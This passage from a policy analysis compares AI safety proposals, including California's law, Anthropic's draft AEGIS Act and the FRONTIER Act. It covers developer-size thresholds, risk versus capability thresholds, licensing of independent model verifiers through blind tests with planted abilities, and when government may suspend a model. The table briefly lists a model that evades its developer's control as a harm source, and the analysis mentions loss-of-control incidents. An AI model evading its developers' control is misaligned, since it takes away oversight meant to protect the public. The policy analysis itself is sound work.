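The proposals differ in how they identify a large company. California uses annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, which uses figures from the previous 36 months, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion,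 and must also hire an independent verifier.

If a startup had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million, it would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under California's law or Anthropic's framework. Spending seems a better measure than revenue for this purpose, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

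All three also require a large training run, so a dangerous model can escape by failing to meet either test. Suppose a law instead covered every model from a large company, and such companies make 40 of the 100 invented models, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The law would miss 10% of dangerous models and catch 31 of the 90 harmless ones, or 34%. That is a good result while dangerous models come almost entirely from rich companies, but it would get worse as dangerous models became cheaper to build. The approach suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting whistleblowers and securing computer systems.

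### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A risk threshold limits how much a model may add to the probability of a given harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

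Suppose a legislature decides that a model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, and that criminals make 100 serious attempts a year. The law would then allow the model to raise each attempt's chance of success by about 1 in 10,000. Testers could not confirm this directly, because they would need about 30,000 failed runs in a row to rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000. They would have to choose an easier task, such as a simulated attack on a company network, and estimate how success at it relates to success in real attacks. If they underestimated real success by a factor of ten, the capability threshold would allow ten times the intended risk.

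The legislature would still have made its value judgement openly, and anyone who disagreed with the threshold could see which step to dispute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. The FRONTIER Act instead has each large developer identify its own thresholds, under minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would write.

### Licensing the evaluators

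If a law sets error rates for tests, someone other than the developer has to check them. California's expert panel proposed in November 2026 that the state license independent verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters. It also suggested that state officials assign evaluations rather than let AI companies choose whom to hire. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

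That pressure gives verifiers a reason to avoid false alarms but not misses. A developer notices at once when a verifier objects to a harmless model, and can hire a different verifier next year, but nobody may ever notice a miss. The FRONTIER Act counters this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomes this as accountability for real-world results.

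Real-world failures will be too rare to tell good verifiers from bad ones. A verifier that misses 20% of dangerous models and sees two of them has a 64% chance of catching both. A licensing agency would learn more from a blind test. It could give every applicant the same set of models, some with a planted ability, and publish how many of the planted abilities each applicant found. American medical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose contents only the test's organisers know. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, verifiers must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods to get a licence. The Under Secretary could add a blind test to those requirements without new legislation.

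These verifiers would accept a developer's protections if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is close to Wald's approach, but it makes the acceptable probability of a catastrophe depend on how useful the model is. If the only danger were a $1 billion disaster, the standard would allow at most a 2% chance of it for a model worth $20 million to society, and at most 50% for one worth $500 million.

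### When the government may block a model

The most drastic trigger in these proposals lets the government stop a model. The US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Two rival proposals would set conditions for such an order: Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which Politico first reported in October, and the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a committee hearing in November. For the AEGIS Act, the table relies on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

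| | AEGIS Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same, from a single incident |
| Source of the harm | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control | Also covers chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and serious crimes such as murder or theft |
| Timing | The risk is foreseeable and imminent | The risk is "present or impending" |
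| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders |
| Required probability | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's draft builds on the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which asks developers to test for four categories of risk, while the draft's blocking condition includes only three sources. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

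The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of the harm, and calls such a risk imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge applying the AEGIS Act might instead ask whether the disaster is close. A model with a steady 10% chance per year of causing a disaster has only about a 1.3% chance of causing one in the next 45 days, so the two readings could lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

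We can estimate what probability would justify an order by comparing its cost with the loss it might prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Suppose a suspension costs the developer and its customers $4 million a day. A provisional order lasting the full 45 days would cost $180 million, so it would be worth issuing if it had at least an 18% chance of averting a $1 billion disaster. A 90-day final order would cost $360 million, so the chance would have to be at least 36%. For a $10 billion disaster, the figures fall to 1.8% and 3.6%. Both texts set a minimum size for the harm, but the right probability depends on the likely size of the harm and the cost of the order.

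The standard of proof is a separate matter. At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and a court can later set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge under the AEGIS Act might want to be persuaded that the model is more likely than not dangerous, but she would then miss 54% of dangerous models on the invented test. If she instead had to be persuaded only that the model more likely than not poses, say, a 5% risk, she could act much earlier. A statute could avoid this confusion by requiring proof, on the balance of the evidence, of at least a 5% chance of the harm within 90 days. The right number is debatable, but judges and developers would know what the Secretary had to prove.

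Nobody could yet check such a trigger's error rate against experience. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The FRONTIER Act would at least collect evidence about smaller events. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on GreaterWrong, points out that three of the act's four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control of a model, don't require any harm. It also criticizes the act because the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

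Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps in their protections before a catastrophe is imminent. Such orders can be justified at much lower odds than a suspension. If closing a security gap costs $5 million, the order is worth issuing when it has at least a 0.5% chance of averting a $1 billion loss, compared with 18% for a 45-day suspension. The FRONTIER Act already allows partial restrictions, for example on particular users or uses, but the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk before imposing any of them.
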